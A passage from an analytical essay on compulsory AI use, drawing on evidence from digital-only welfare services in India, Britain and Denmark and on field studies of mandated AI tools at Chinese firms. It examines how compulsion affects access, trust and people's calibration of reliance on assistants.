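Frequent AI users could be promoted much more often than other workers even if refusing harmed nobody's career, for instance if they worked in occupations where promotion is more common. Comparing people within the same occupation would correct for that, but not for every bias. Ambitious staff may take up whatever their managers favour, which would make refusal look more harmful than it is. The bias can also go the other way. Executives at the large accounting and consulting firms told the Financial Times that senior managers and partners were harder to persuade to use AI than junior staff. If the people who refuse mostly have secure positions already, their careers will make refusal look safer than it would be for a junior employee.

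The experiment by Meyers and colleagues avoids this problem because it randomly assigned what each manager learned about a writer. But it measured how using AI affected trust in a one-off online task, with no promotions at stake. A similar experiment could test the effect of refusal by giving managers personnel files that are identical except that some mention the employee declined to use the firm's assistant, and asking whom they would promote.

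Accenture could learn more from its own records by comparing the promotions of senior managers who rarely logged in, before and after February 2026, in the countries the policy covers and in the 12 it exempts. If these managers' chances of promotion fell only where the policy applied, the policy would be the likely cause. The comparison would still be imperfect, because employment law and business conditions differ between countries, and some managers may have logged in every week without using the tools for their work.

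## What people lose when services go digital-only

Governments made people use digital systems long before AI assistants existed, and researchers have studied what happened to those who couldn't or wouldn't use them. This evidence is better than the evidence on careers, because it is easier to tell whether a household received its food or benefits than whether a worker missed a promotion. However, most of it concerns people who were unable to use a system, and their position differs from that of a claimant who can use an AI assistant but distrusts it.

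### Biometric checks on food rations

India's Public Distribution System sells heavily subsidised grain to poor households through licensed local shops. In 2016 the state of Jharkhand began equipping these shops with machines that checked a customer's fingerprint against Aadhaar, the national identity database. Until then, households only had to show a ration card. The state wanted to stop shopkeepers from recording sales that never happened and selling the grain elsewhere.

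In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) evaluated the change with a randomised experiment. The machines went first to 87 of 132 sub-districts, chosen at random, and the other 45 served as a comparison group.

On average, the fingerprint check made little difference to how much food households received or how much grain went missing. Collecting rations cost households about 17% more, counting their time and wasted trips. But the roughly 23% of households that hadn't linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the change saw the value of their food fall by about 10%. If nobody else's rations changed, the average loss across all households would be only 2.3%, which a survey could easily miss. A government that looked only at the average might conclude that the check had harmed nobody.

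In 2017 the state also began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send, subtracting whatever a shop should still have had in stock. Some shopkeepers had sold that grain illegally months earlier, so they now had too little for their customers. Muralidharan and colleagues found that corruption fell, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms. They attributed most of the harm to how the government managed the transition. For example, it could have written off the old shortfalls and still used the machines.

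### Britain's online benefit

Universal Credit, which replaces six British benefits including housing benefit, is closer to the claimant's situation. People normally apply for it and manage it online. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Full Service Survey* (2018) drew on phone interviews with 1,014 claimants in spring 2017, about four months into their claims. Of these, 54% had registered online alone and 21% had done so with help. The remaining 25% hadn't managed to register online. Most of them had registered with staff at a jobcentre, and a few had registered by phone.

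The department also reports that 98% of claimants claimed online, perhaps because claims made at a jobcentre still go through the website. Anyone who saw only that figure would think almost everybody could use the service.

These people struggled more with the registration process than with getting online, since 96% of claimants had regular internet access. Among those who did register online, 30% found it difficult, especially proving their identity, and 21% needed three or more attempts. People with long-term health conditions were more likely to need help.

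Of the 210 claimants who registered online with help, half got it from a friend or relative, another 10% from a partner, and only 17% from a jobcentre adviser. A claimant with nobody to ask would presumably have found registering much harder.

The survey also missed the people who matter most here, those who had given up on the website, because the interviewers spoke only to people who had successfully made a claim. The figures are nine years old.

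The Department for Work and Pensions' *Assisted Digital overview*, guidance for its staff, describes the support for people who struggle to claim online. Staff first coach them, by phone or at a jobcentre, to make the claim online, but may not enter the information for them. Someone who still can't manage may claim by phone, and staff may arrange a home visit in exceptional circumstances. The guidance treats owning a smartphone or having a Facebook account as a hint that a person could cope online with some help, although posting photographs takes different skills from proving one's identity to a government website.

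Under the instructions for staff, anyone who could use the website but insists on claiming by phone "must be allowed to do so". The phone option is therefore open to people who refuse to go online as well as those who can't. But this rule comes at the end of the document, after instructions to encourage people to go online, so a claimant might never learn that insisting would work.

### Denmark's compulsory mailbox

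Danish authorities send letters to an electronic mailbox called Digital Post. According to lifeindenmark.dk's *Digital Post*, people receive it from the age of 15 and must read what arrives, which may include hospital appointments. People who are unable to use it can apply for paper letters instead.

Applicants for an exemption must meet at least one of eight conditions. These include a disability that prevents them from using the mailbox, having no computer, smartphone or tablet at home, limited Danish, and difficulty in getting the electronic identity needed to log in. Preferring paper isn't a listed condition, so people who merely dislike the system would have to persuade their municipality that they had "other special circumstances". Applicants have to apply in person or send someone with a signed authorisation. The exemption has no end date.

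Since June 2023, an exemption has also freed people from having to use many of the state's online self-services. According to lifeindenmark.dk's *Mandatory self-service*, authorities must offer an alternative to exempt people who tell them about their exemption. They must also offer one to people without an exemption if special circumstances, such as a lack of digital skills, prevent them from using the online service.

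In the first quarter of 2026, 238,479 people were exempt from Digital Post and 4,860,331 were registered, according to the Agency for Digital Government's *Digital Post User-Data*. That means just under 5% were exempt, though some of them had simply left Denmark. In a 2025 survey, 81% of citizens said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the system.

Many more people struggle with digital government services than are exempt from Digital Post. *Borgere der har svært ved den digitale kontakt med det offentlige 2025* (2025), a fact sheet from Denmark's Agency for Digital Government, estimates that 16.5% of the population has difficulty with these services, down from 18.3% a year earlier. About 10% use them with difficulty and 6.5% don't use them at all. Only a third of the non-users are exempt from Digital Post, so roughly 4% of the population neither uses digital services nor has an exemption.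 Some of them get help from relatives, but others may have official letters they have never opened.

The oldest people are much less likely to use the services. The Agency for Digital Government's *Tilliden til den digitale offentlige sektor 2025* (2025), a study of trust in digital government, found that 19% of people aged 75 to 84 and 46% of those aged 85 to 89 didn't use them, compared with 2% to 6% in younger groups.

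Danes can formally authorise a relative to act for them online, and about 3.3 million such authorisations were active in December 2025. Around 93% of the people who struggle have at least one close relative who might help, but only 47% know they can authorise one. The agency says it doesn't yet know how many of these relatives are able or willing to help.

If a claimant's daughter handles the application, the daughter has to decide how far to believe the assistant. The claimant relies on her daughter's judgement and may never see the assistant's answer. Advice about calibration therefore has to reach helpers, who may never have claimed the benefit themselves.

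### People who cannot and people who will not

About 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, while 6 billion used the internet, according to ITU's *Year in review 2025* (2025). In Britain, where most services assume that people are online, Good Things Foundation's *Digital Nation 2026* (2026) puts the number offline at 2.2 million. In addition, 8 million British adults lack basic digital skills. *Digital adoption and digital disadvantage today*, by the communications regulator Ofcom, also suggests that many barriers arise after people get online. Groups that may be at greater risk include disabled people, people with limited English and those who go online only by smartphone.

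None of these figures measures how many people are refusing digital services. Dao's account of the right to stay offline defines the people at risk as those who "cannot or do not go online". A law that guarantees a paper form can treat both groups alike, since both need the form, but advice about reliance has to distinguish them because it is useful only to people who have a choice.

The Universal Credit survey asked 235 people why they hadn't claimed online. Their most common answers show how hard it is to separate the two groups:

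| Reason for not claiming online | Share | Unable or unwilling? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar with computers or the internet | 26% | Unable without help |
| No access to a computer or the internet | 16% | Unable |
| Worried about making a mistake | 14% | Could be either |
| Preferred to talk to someone | 14% | Probably unwilling |
| Didn't know it was possible | 9% | Neither |

The 14% who preferred to talk to someone were only about 3% of everyone surveyed, which suggests that outright refusal was rare, at least among people who obtained the benefit. Those who worried about mistakes are the most interesting group for calibration, because a person who expects to fill in a form wrongly, and knows that an error could delay her rent, may be judging her own reliability quite accurately.

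More recent British figures seem to show the opposite pattern. ISPreview's *Ofcom Find 6 Percent of All UK Adults…* (2026) reports that 68% of adults without home internet said they weren't interested or felt no need for it. But 83% of those without home internet were 65 or older, and someone who has long found computers confusing may well say she isn't interested, yet might answer differently if a patient neighbour offered to teach her.

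Good Things Foundation reports that 72% of British adults lack confidence in using AI in daily life. Some may not know how to start, while others may have tried it and noticed its mistakes. The first group needs teaching, but the second may already be well calibrated, and a campaign to raise everyone's confidence could make the second group's judgement worse.

In the earlier payoff model, a claimant who doesn't use the only channel ends up with −30 points. If she can use the assistant but refuses because she wrongly believes it is unreliable, evidence that it is right 95% of the time would help her a lot, because accepting its output would give her 85 points. If she can't use it, she stays at −30 regardless of how accurate it is or what she believes about its accuracy. A helper, a translation or an in-person counter would help her.

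### When only an assistant can do it

Gabriel and colleagues applied this concern to AI assistants in 2024, pointing out that if people can do something only through an assistant, anyone without access to one loses the ability to do it. They imagined a future in which people need an assistant to book a hospital appointment or get service from their phone company. Many companies already made customers start with an automated agent.

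They distinguished three ways a person can be worse off than other users. She may have no assistant, perhaps because she can't pay for one. She may have one that is slower or less capable for people like her, but still useful. Or she may have access only to one that harms her, for instance by making mistakes that lead an office to penalise her. In that last case, she might be better off without an assistant.

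The payoff model gives a rough idea of where that happens. Someone who can't check the assistant's output gets −30 points by going without it and 300*p* − 200 by accepting it, where *p* is the probability that the output is right. She does better without it if *p* is below about 57%. An assistant's accuracy might be well above that level for most claimants and below it for those who speak a language its developers hardly tested. More generally, Gabriel and colleagues note that a compulsory system that performs badly for a willing user can disadvantage her in the same way as opting out.

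In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested five companies' speech recognition systems and found that they got about 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones. Newer systems are much better, but some users respond to such failures by changing their accent or dialect until the system recognizes their words, and this habit can outlast the failures. It gets them through the call, but Gabriel and colleagues note that it also makes the fault harder for developers to detect.

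### How far the comparison with AI holds

An assistant may be much easier to use than the systems in India, Britain and Denmark. A claimant who can't find her way around a website might be able to describe her situation aloud. She could still face some of the same barriers, because an office that sends private information through an assistant has to know who is asking. Universal Credit claimants found proving their identity especially difficult, and an assistant they could use only after logging in wouldn't help them with that.

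A family that fails a fingerprint check knows it has gone home without rice, but a claimant whose assistant wrongly tells her that she doesn't qualify may not apply at all. She would suffer the same loss as someone shut out of the system, but she would have no reason to complain, and the office would have no failed application to count. The older cases may therefore understate how much harm a faulty assistant could do unnoticed.

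Health care offers some of the clearest evidence about assistants as a first point of contact. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. They randomly assigned people to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home. The models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full descriptions directly, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. Those people were also no better than the comparison group at choosing where to seek care.

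People often left out important details, and the models sometimes gave them a mix of good and bad suggestions to choose from. The models date from 2024, and current ones may be better at asking for missing details. Still, a benefits office that tested its assistant on complete, well-written cases could get an excellent result and learn little about how the assistant would serve a worried claimant who doesn't know which facts matter.

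Companies have also found it hard to replace people on the phone. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union said calls were rising and managers were having to answer them. The bank apologised in August and reversed the cuts. The payments company Klarna had promoted its AI assistant as doing the work of hundreds of agents, but a few months before the bank's announcement it had begun recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

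Neither company published how often its assistant was wrong or how many customers gave up before reaching a person. Both companies' customers could go elsewhere, and the bank's union could challenge its figures. If claimants hang up in frustration, a benefits office may record fewer calls and count that as a success.

### Refusal and exclusion among blind job seekers

*AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* shows how refusal and inability can overlap in one person. It draws on 2024 interviews with 17 blind and low-vision people about looking for work, a process in which employers often use software to screen applications. Ten of the 17 were unemployed.

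Some participants avoided AI by choice. One feared that employers' screening software would reject everyone who answered that they didn't drive, whereas a human recruiter might still call. Another thought AI wasn't yet useful for finding jobs, but noticed that job sites already used it to match people with vacancies. That participant couldn't opt out of the matching by avoiding chatbots.

Others had tried the tools and had good reason to doubt them. LinkedIn's AI kept writing in one woman's profile that she could program in languages she didn't know, including Java. She caught the error because it was about her own skills. Mistakes in layout are harder for a blind applicant to catch, and several participants suspected that software judged their applications partly on formatting they couldn't see.

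Accessibility was also unpredictable. One participant had "luckily" found that recently used assistants worked with a screen reader, software that reads a display aloud. Another said ChatGPT's accessibility problems had gone but worried that they might return. If an update made the assistant unusable, she would stop using it, and her activity log would look the same as if she had refused it. The researchers therefore describe refusal among blind job seekers as often "entangled with exclusion" and recommend that employers treat a high opt-out rate as a sign that a system may be inaccessible.

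Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this is. The participants were fairly comfortable with technology, so the study probably missed people who struggle more. Most participants had to guess how employers' software worked. One had asked ChatGPT which keywords an employer's system would look for, a tactic that makes sense only if ChatGPT guesses well.

### How assistants widen access

The same interviews contain some of the best evidence for the other side. When a job site didn't work with a screen reader, one participant photographed the screen and had an AI describe where the cursor was and which way to move it. Another used AI to describe inaccessible images, through a service that also let her call a human to check the descriptions. AI helped both of them get past someone else's bad design, and the option to call a human gave the second participant a practical way to calibrate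 her reliance on the AI.

Assistants can also make official language easier to read. Zaretsky and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to rewrite 50 hospital discharge summaries for patients, and the average reading level fell from US eleventh grade to sixth grade. Doctors gave the rewritten versions the top mark for accuracy in 54 of 100 reviews but raised safety concerns in 18, mostly because information was missing. A housing office could use a newer model to simplify its decision letters, as long as someone checked that they still included the appeal deadline.

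Translation could help some of the Danes who qualify for paper letters because their Danish is limited. Digital Post has an English menu, but the authorities' messages are in Danish, and presumably most paper letters are too. Someone with an exemption therefore still gets letters she can't read, which an AI assistant could explain in seconds. The quality of the translation may depend on her language, though. Brewster and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT translated children's hospital discharge instructions into Spanish and Portuguese about as well as professionals did, but did worse than professionals in Haitian Creole.

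Voice services can reach people who don't read easily in any language. In 2023 developers in India launched Jugalbandi, a WhatsApp chatbot that lets villagers ask about government programmes by voice in several Indian languages. It replies in the same language, using information that the government often publishes only in English. Early accounts describe individual villagers finding scholarships and pensions this way, but they don't show how many people received money they would otherwise have missed, or how many the chatbot misinformed.

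The people who gain most from these uses are often the least able to check the assistant's output. Someone who reads no Danish can't tell that her assistant has mistranslated a deadline in a letter, and a blind applicant may be unable to tell that an assistant has misdescribed a form. They may still be right to use it, since an imperfect translation can be far better than none. They would also lose more by refusing it than someone who could read the letter herself.

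## Whether compelled use improves or damages judgement

A worker who has to use an assistant every day might become a better judge of it. She might also get used to its errors, or resent the rule so much that she ignores good advice. Two field studies at Chinese companies followed staff who had to use AI. Other experiments add evidence about resentment, trust and confidence, though none involved an employer's mandate.

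### A sales team with no choice

An online education company in China offers prospective students a trial class, and its sales staff pick the teacher. The company built an algorithm that could pick the teacher for them, but the staff used it for only about a fifth of their bookings. They often saved it for the students who seemed least likely to buy lessons.

In *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, Xinyu Cao, Chenshan Hu, Jiankun Sun and Dennis Zhang report that the company took this choice away from some staff for three weeks from the end of May 2019. Fifty-nine had to use the algorithm for every booking, 53 had to pick every teacher themselves, and another 59 could do either. Compulsory use raised voluntary use over the following month by 15.8 percentage points. Sun writes in Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* that the effect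 didn't fade during that month.

Using the algorithm more is an improvement only if its choices were good enough, and they seem to have been. Cao and colleagues estimate in *Appendices for “How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption”* that compulsory use changed the share of bookings that led to a sale by about 0.3 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The algorithm was therefore about as good as the staff, and it saved them the work of choosing.

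Staff had underrated it because of the way they had tried it out. Suppose a good lead has a 20% chance of buying and a poor lead has a 5% chance, whoever picks the teacher. A worker has 50 of each and gives the algorithm 20 leads, most of them poor:

| Who picks the teacher | Good leads | Poor leads | Expected sales | Sales rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4 | 16 | 1.6 | 8% |
| Worker | 46 | 34 | 10.9 | 13.6% |

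The algorithm is exactly as good as the worker but looks much worse, so she avoids using it for her good leads and collects more of the same misleading evidence. If she has to use it for all 100 leads, she can expect 12.5 sales, the same total as before, and she can see that the algorithm hasn't reduced her sales. After the real experiment, staff who had faced the rule also used the algorithm more for good leads.

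Among staff who had to use the algorithm, those whose sales rates rose most during the three weeks tended to use it most afterwards. The researchers found no such link among staff who had been free to choose. In CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?*, Cao rejects habit as the explanation, because habit should have affected everyone in much the same way. Staff had also learned little when they were free to choose before the experiment, since a worker's use of the algorithm didn't depend on how well its recent bookings had sold.

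This is good evidence that compulsion can correct a mistaken belief, but some staff may have reached the right conclusion for a poor reason. Sales rates rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points in both the compulsory and free groups, so the algorithm probably didn't cause the rise. A worker in the compulsory group made only about 70 bookings in three weeks. If one booking in 20 led to a sale (the real rate is confidential), she would expect three or four sales, but could easily get two or five by luck. She might then give the algorithm too much credit for five sales or blame it unfairly for two. Individual changes in use ranged from a fall of 42 percentage points to a rise of 85.

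The experiment also can't show whether staff could tell good picks from bad ones. The screen for the compulsory group didn't list the available teachers, so staff in that group couldn't compare the algorithm's choice with their own or overrule it. Even afterwards, nobody could know whether a different teacher would have made the sale.

### Two hundred queries a month

A mandate can also leave staff in control of their work and only count how often they open the tool. Gong and colleagues studied such a rule at the Chinese medical-device company that later halved its quota. On 1 March 2025 the company gave its roughly 5,000 non-production staff an assistant that could search technical documents, customer records and regulations. Only 14.8% of them tried it that month, so the chief executive's office told them all to make at least 200 queries a month.

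An earlier case note by Gong, Li and Pu (2026), *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption*, describes the penalties. Anyone who made fewer than 180 queries received a formal warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if it happened again.

By the end of June, 59.1% of staff had used the assistant at least once, many of them probably because of the rule. Users mostly aimed for the target. Of the monthly totals above zero, 12% were exactly 200 and 95% were no higher than 220. Staff made about 3% of the month's queries on each working day in the first half of the month, and 7% to 8% on each of the last few days.

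Gong and colleagues could read the queries. They counted a query as repeated if the same person had already typed exactly the same words that month, and they used a language model to identify personal or off-task questions. The model's labels agreed well with those of human readers. Repeated and off-task queries made up 31% of the total, so many staff were apparently using the assistant only nominally for at least part of their quota.

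In July the company's headquarters, which hadn't looked at the queries, lowered the target to 100 because branches had complained about how long it took to reach 200.

| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly totals exactly on target | 12% | 11% |
| Monthly totals more than 10% above target | 5% | 25% |
| Repeated or off-task queries | 31% | 18% |

Headquarters announced the lower target in a memo rather than a formal notice, and some branches waited for confirmation before applying it. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July, eight switched later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. This accidental difference in timing allows a better comparison than a simple before-and-after one, which can mislead because other things change between spring and autumn.

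The researchers could therefore compare branches that had switched with branches that hadn't in the same month. Suppose average queries fell from 100 to 65 in branches that switched and from 100 to 95 in those that didn't. Something that affected the whole company, such as a holiday, would presumably explain the fall of 5, and the lower target would explain the other 30.

This comparison works only if both kinds of branch would have followed the same trend without the switch. Gong and colleagues found that the branches had similar staff and similar earlier use of the assistant, and that their trends hadn't diverged before the switch. They also shuffled the switching dates at random 1,000 times, and the effects on queries and sales in the real data lay far outside the usual range of the shuffled results.

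Lowering the target reduced use by 28.7 queries per person per month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for 26.0 of those, about 90% of the fall. Other queries fell by only 2.7, which could easily be chance, and queries that the researchers rated most relevant to a person's job rose by 11.5. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%, but the sales figures covered only eight branches, though more than 500 people.

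Sales may have risen because staff made better use of the assistant's advice, or because they spent less time typing pointless questions and had more time to sell. Gong and colleagues can't separate these explanations, and they couldn't see whether anyone acted on the answers. They also can't tell how much the original mandate helped or harmed the company, because it began in every branch at once.

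The quota could give a worker biased evidence too. If she asks the assistant 60 trivial questions on the last two days of the month, she may see 60 good answers and learn nothing about how well it handles medical-device regulations. She might then overrate it because she gives it mostly easy questions. The sales staff made the opposite error, underrating their algorithm because they gave it mostly poor leads.

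### Accepting a rule or fighting it

People's feelings about a rule may also affect what they think of the tool. Psychologists have found that people sometimes persuade themselves that a restriction is reasonable (rationalisation) and sometimes resist it and value the lost freedom more (reactance). Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that the response depends on whether the restriction is certain.

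In their first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some also read that the lower limits would definitely take effect, and others that they would take effect if a majority of officials voted for them, which was likely. Compared with students who read only about safety, those told the change was certain viewed it more favourably, and those told it was likely viewed it less favourably, though the second difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both effects came from students who drove often.

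The students might have assumed that a law certain to pass must be a good one. To test this, Laurin and colleagues asked 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. When the ban applied to their own country, people cared less about using their phones at the wheel if it was certain and more if it was uncertain. The ban in India had neither effect. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They’re Stuck With*, Laurin explained that if she can't do anything about a restriction, "I'm better off if I just give up".

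This suggests that people who are required to use an assistant can misjudge it in two opposite ways. Because the claimant's office has permanently closed its counter, she may convince herself that its assistant is better than it is. If the refund worker has heard that her firm could drop its quota next quarter, she may judge her assistant too harshly. Both attitudes would depend on how permanent the rule seemed, when they should depend on how often the assistant is right.

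That prediction goes beyond what the experiments tested. Laurin and colleagues measured what people thought of a rule and of the freedom it removed, not what they believed about facts. The claimant could decide that closing the counter was sensible and still know that the assistant makes mistakes about self-employed income. The participants also read about proposed laws rather than living under them. The researchers note that people might not rationalise a restriction they found sudden or abhorrent.

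The sales experiment fits the theory poorly. Laurin and colleagues don't count a temporary restriction as absolute, so staff who knew the rule would last only three weeks should have turned against the algorithm. On average they used it more, perhaps because what they learned from their results outweighed any resentment. Cao still warns that staff who feel pressured without knowing why may become more resistant.

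Older research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, predicted that people who chose to write an essay against their own opinion would move towards its view more than people who were made to write it, because those who were made to had an excuse. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* tested this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories and didn't find the predicted difference. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that people's attitudes shifted whether or not they had a choice. Writing an essay is unlike using an assistant, but a worker who has to use one probably shouldn't assume that her reluctance will keep her from coming to share her employer's enthusiasm.

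### What more trust does to mistakes

If compulsion does change how much people trust an assistant, we also need to know how that trust affects their decisions. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) measured this in *Adjust for Trust*, with doctors diagnosing invented patients and members of the public answering science questions. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

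When doctors and the AI initially disagreed, the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% at other times. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% at other times. The pattern was the same for science questions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed.

More trust therefore trades one kind of mistake for another. As a rough illustration, suppose a mandate raised doctors' trust enough that they rejected 40% of correct advice instead of 68%, but accepted 26% of wrong advice instead of 8%. Suppose also that the doctor was right whenever the AI was wrong. If the AI was right in 60 of 100 disagreements, doctors would make about ten more correct diagnoses. If it was right in only 20, they would make about nine fewer. The mandate would increase correct diagnoses if the AI was right in more than about 39% of disagreements,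 but it would not make doctors better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

Srinivasan and Thomason recorded people's trust but didn't assign it, so trust may not have caused all of these differences. Doctors who were less sure of the answers might have trusted the AI more and also been worse at spotting its errors. Only 20 doctors took part in this comparison.

The same researchers found a way to reduce both kinds of mistake without letting anyone stop using the AI. When a person's trust was below 5, the system gave reasons for its answer. When it was above 8, the system gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. In a test on the science questions with a real but now old language model, Llama 3.1, the share of right answers that distrustful people rejected fell from 65% to 44%, and the share of wrong answers that trusting people accepted fell from 56% to 42%. In a separate experiment,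 a compulsory ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance among trusting users. A message claiming that the AI was thinking didn't help distrustful users.

An employer could build these measures into a compulsory assistant, but they depend on knowing how much each person trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate this from the record of earlier answers and had only moderate success. Asking people might not work either, because a worker who fears her employer could claim more trust than she has. An office that wanted people to accept its assistant could also keep the reassurances for people who distrust it and drop the warnings for people who trust it.

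### Copying answers and losing confidence

How far people should rely on an assistant also depends on how well they can do without it. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes a study in which Yidan Yin and colleagues tested whether using AI changes people's confidence in their own ability. They recruited about 270 people who worked in human resources, communications or management and gave them two writing tasks like those in their jobs.

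For the first task, the researchers told some people to write by hand, some to develop their own ideas with AI, and others to copy and paste the AI's output. Everyone did the second task without AI. Compared with people who had written by hand, those who copied reported nearly 20% less ownership of the result. They were also nearly 10% less confident that they could do such work without AI, and found the work nearly 10% less meaningful. People who had developed their own ideas with AI did not differ meaningfully from those who wrote by hand.

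Copying raised enjoyment and satisfaction by up to 29% on the first task. On the second task, however, the people who had copied were 21% less satisfied with their writing than those who had written manually throughout, and their confidence remained lower. Penn State takes this to mean that returning to manual work doesn't easily undo the damage, but a session of 20 to 30 minutes is limited evidence for that conclusion.

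In the payoff model, a loss of confidence could matter even if the worker's skill stayed the same. Under the mandate, she does best by using the assistant nominally and doing the work herself, which is worth 35 points because she is right 80% of the time. If months of copying led her to think she was right only 72% of the time, she would value her own work at 11 points and prefer to check the assistant's output, which is worth 16. She would lose 19 points per task, even though her opinion of the assistant was accurate.

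Yin and colleagues measured confidence, not skill, so they can't say whether the people who copied were underrating themselves. Some may have been overconfident to begin with. *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (The Star, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 1,923 adults in Canada and the United States. Those who accepted AI output passively had less confidence in their own reasoning, while those who challenged it had more. The survey can't establish the cause, because people who already doubt themselves may be more inclined to accept what an assistant tells them.

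Requiring workers to use an assistant doesn't have to make them copy its answers. The refund firm could keep the worker's daily target the same and ask her to decide each claim before seeing the assistant's answer. That would be closer to the arrangement that did no measurable harm, and she would keep finding out how good her own judgement was.

### When compulsory use is likely to help

Forced exposure can correct unfounded distrust, and the sales experiment is the best evidence. But the experiment had several features that many mandates lack. The algorithm was about as good as the staff, who had to use it on every kind of lead and could soon see whether each student had bought lessons. After three weeks, they were free to act on what they had learned.

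The housing claimant has almost none of these advantages, and she can learn very little about the assistant from a single application. The refund worker handles many claims, but unless somebody tells her which decisions were wrong, she could process thousands without learning the assistant's error rate.

A short trial with feedback is enough to detect a bad tool. On ten typical claims, an assistant that is right 60% of the time should make about four mistakes, while one that is right 95% of the time will often make none. Learning about rare cases takes longer. If one claim in 50 is unusual and a worker handles 150 a week, she will see only about nine unusual claims in three weeks. Staff could therefore finish a short trial with a fair idea of the assistant's average accuracy but trust it too much on the unusual claims where it is weakest.

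Compulsion may also be unnecessary. The sales company could have assigned a random sample of each worker's leads to the algorithm and shown everyone the results. A worker who distrusts an assistant because she has only used it on poor leads might change her mind after seeing how it performs on a random sample. Cao recommends that firms show staff how well a tool works, but the experiment compared compulsion with free choice and didn't test the effect of information alone.

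Nobody knows what would have happened if the algorithm had been bad. Staff might have noticed their falling sales and dropped the algorithm as soon as they could, or they might have grown used to it. The quota study leaves this open too, because it didn't measure how often the assistant was right. Neither study tested whether people accepted good outputs and rejected bad ones, so neither shows whether compelled use improves or damages the kind of judgement that matters for calibration.

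### The missing experiment

Researchers could test whether compelled use improves or damages judgement by varying compulsion and the tool's reliability independently. They might recruit people who process refunds and give them old claims whose correct outcomes are known. Half would get an assistant that is right 90% of the time, and half would get one that is right 60% of the time. Within each half, some would have to consult it on every claim or lose pay, and the others could consult it when they liked. Everyone could overrule it and would learn the correct answer after each claim.

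After several days of this, all participants would take the same test, deciding each claim once before seeing the assistant's advice and again after, as in most laboratory studies of reliance. The researchers would compare how often each group accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice. They should also ask participants how often they think the assistant is right about each kind of claim, because someone may know the assistant is unreliable and follow it anyway to save effort.

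Varying reliability matters because different theories can predict the same result when the tool is good:

| What compulsion mainly does | Effect with a reliable assistant | Effect with an unreliable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gives people fairer evidence | Less under-reliance | Less over-reliance |
| Makes them rationalise the rule | Less under-reliance | More over-reliance |
| Makes them resist the rule | More under-reliance | Less over-reliance |

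With a reliable assistant, learning and rationalisation are hard to tell apart because both lead people to follow more of its advice. Cao and colleagues partly separated them by showing that each worker's later use tracked that worker's sales. An unreliable assistant would make the difference much clearer, because people who had learned from its errors would accept less of its bad advice, while people who had rationalised the rule requiring its use would accept more.

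People who are free to choose will probably consult the assistant less often, so a difference between the groups might come from practice rather than compulsion. To control for this, the researchers could add another group and pair each member with a free participant. The member would have to consult the assistant on exactly the claims where that participant had asked for help, so both would see the same amount of advice. The researchers could also test the prediction from Laurin and colleagues directly by telling some of those under a mandate that the rule was permanent and others that managers might soon drop it.

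The experiment needn't be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between over-reliance rates of 20% and 30%, each group would need about 290 decisions in which the participant was right at first and the assistant was wrong. If each person made ten such decisions, each group would need 29 people, or perhaps twice as many because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

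Old claims also make it safe to test a bad assistant. Before closing its counter, a housing office could run a similar study with invented applications, using both experienced staff and people who had never claimed the benefit. It shouldn't plant errors in real applications, because a claimant who accepted an error might lose her home.
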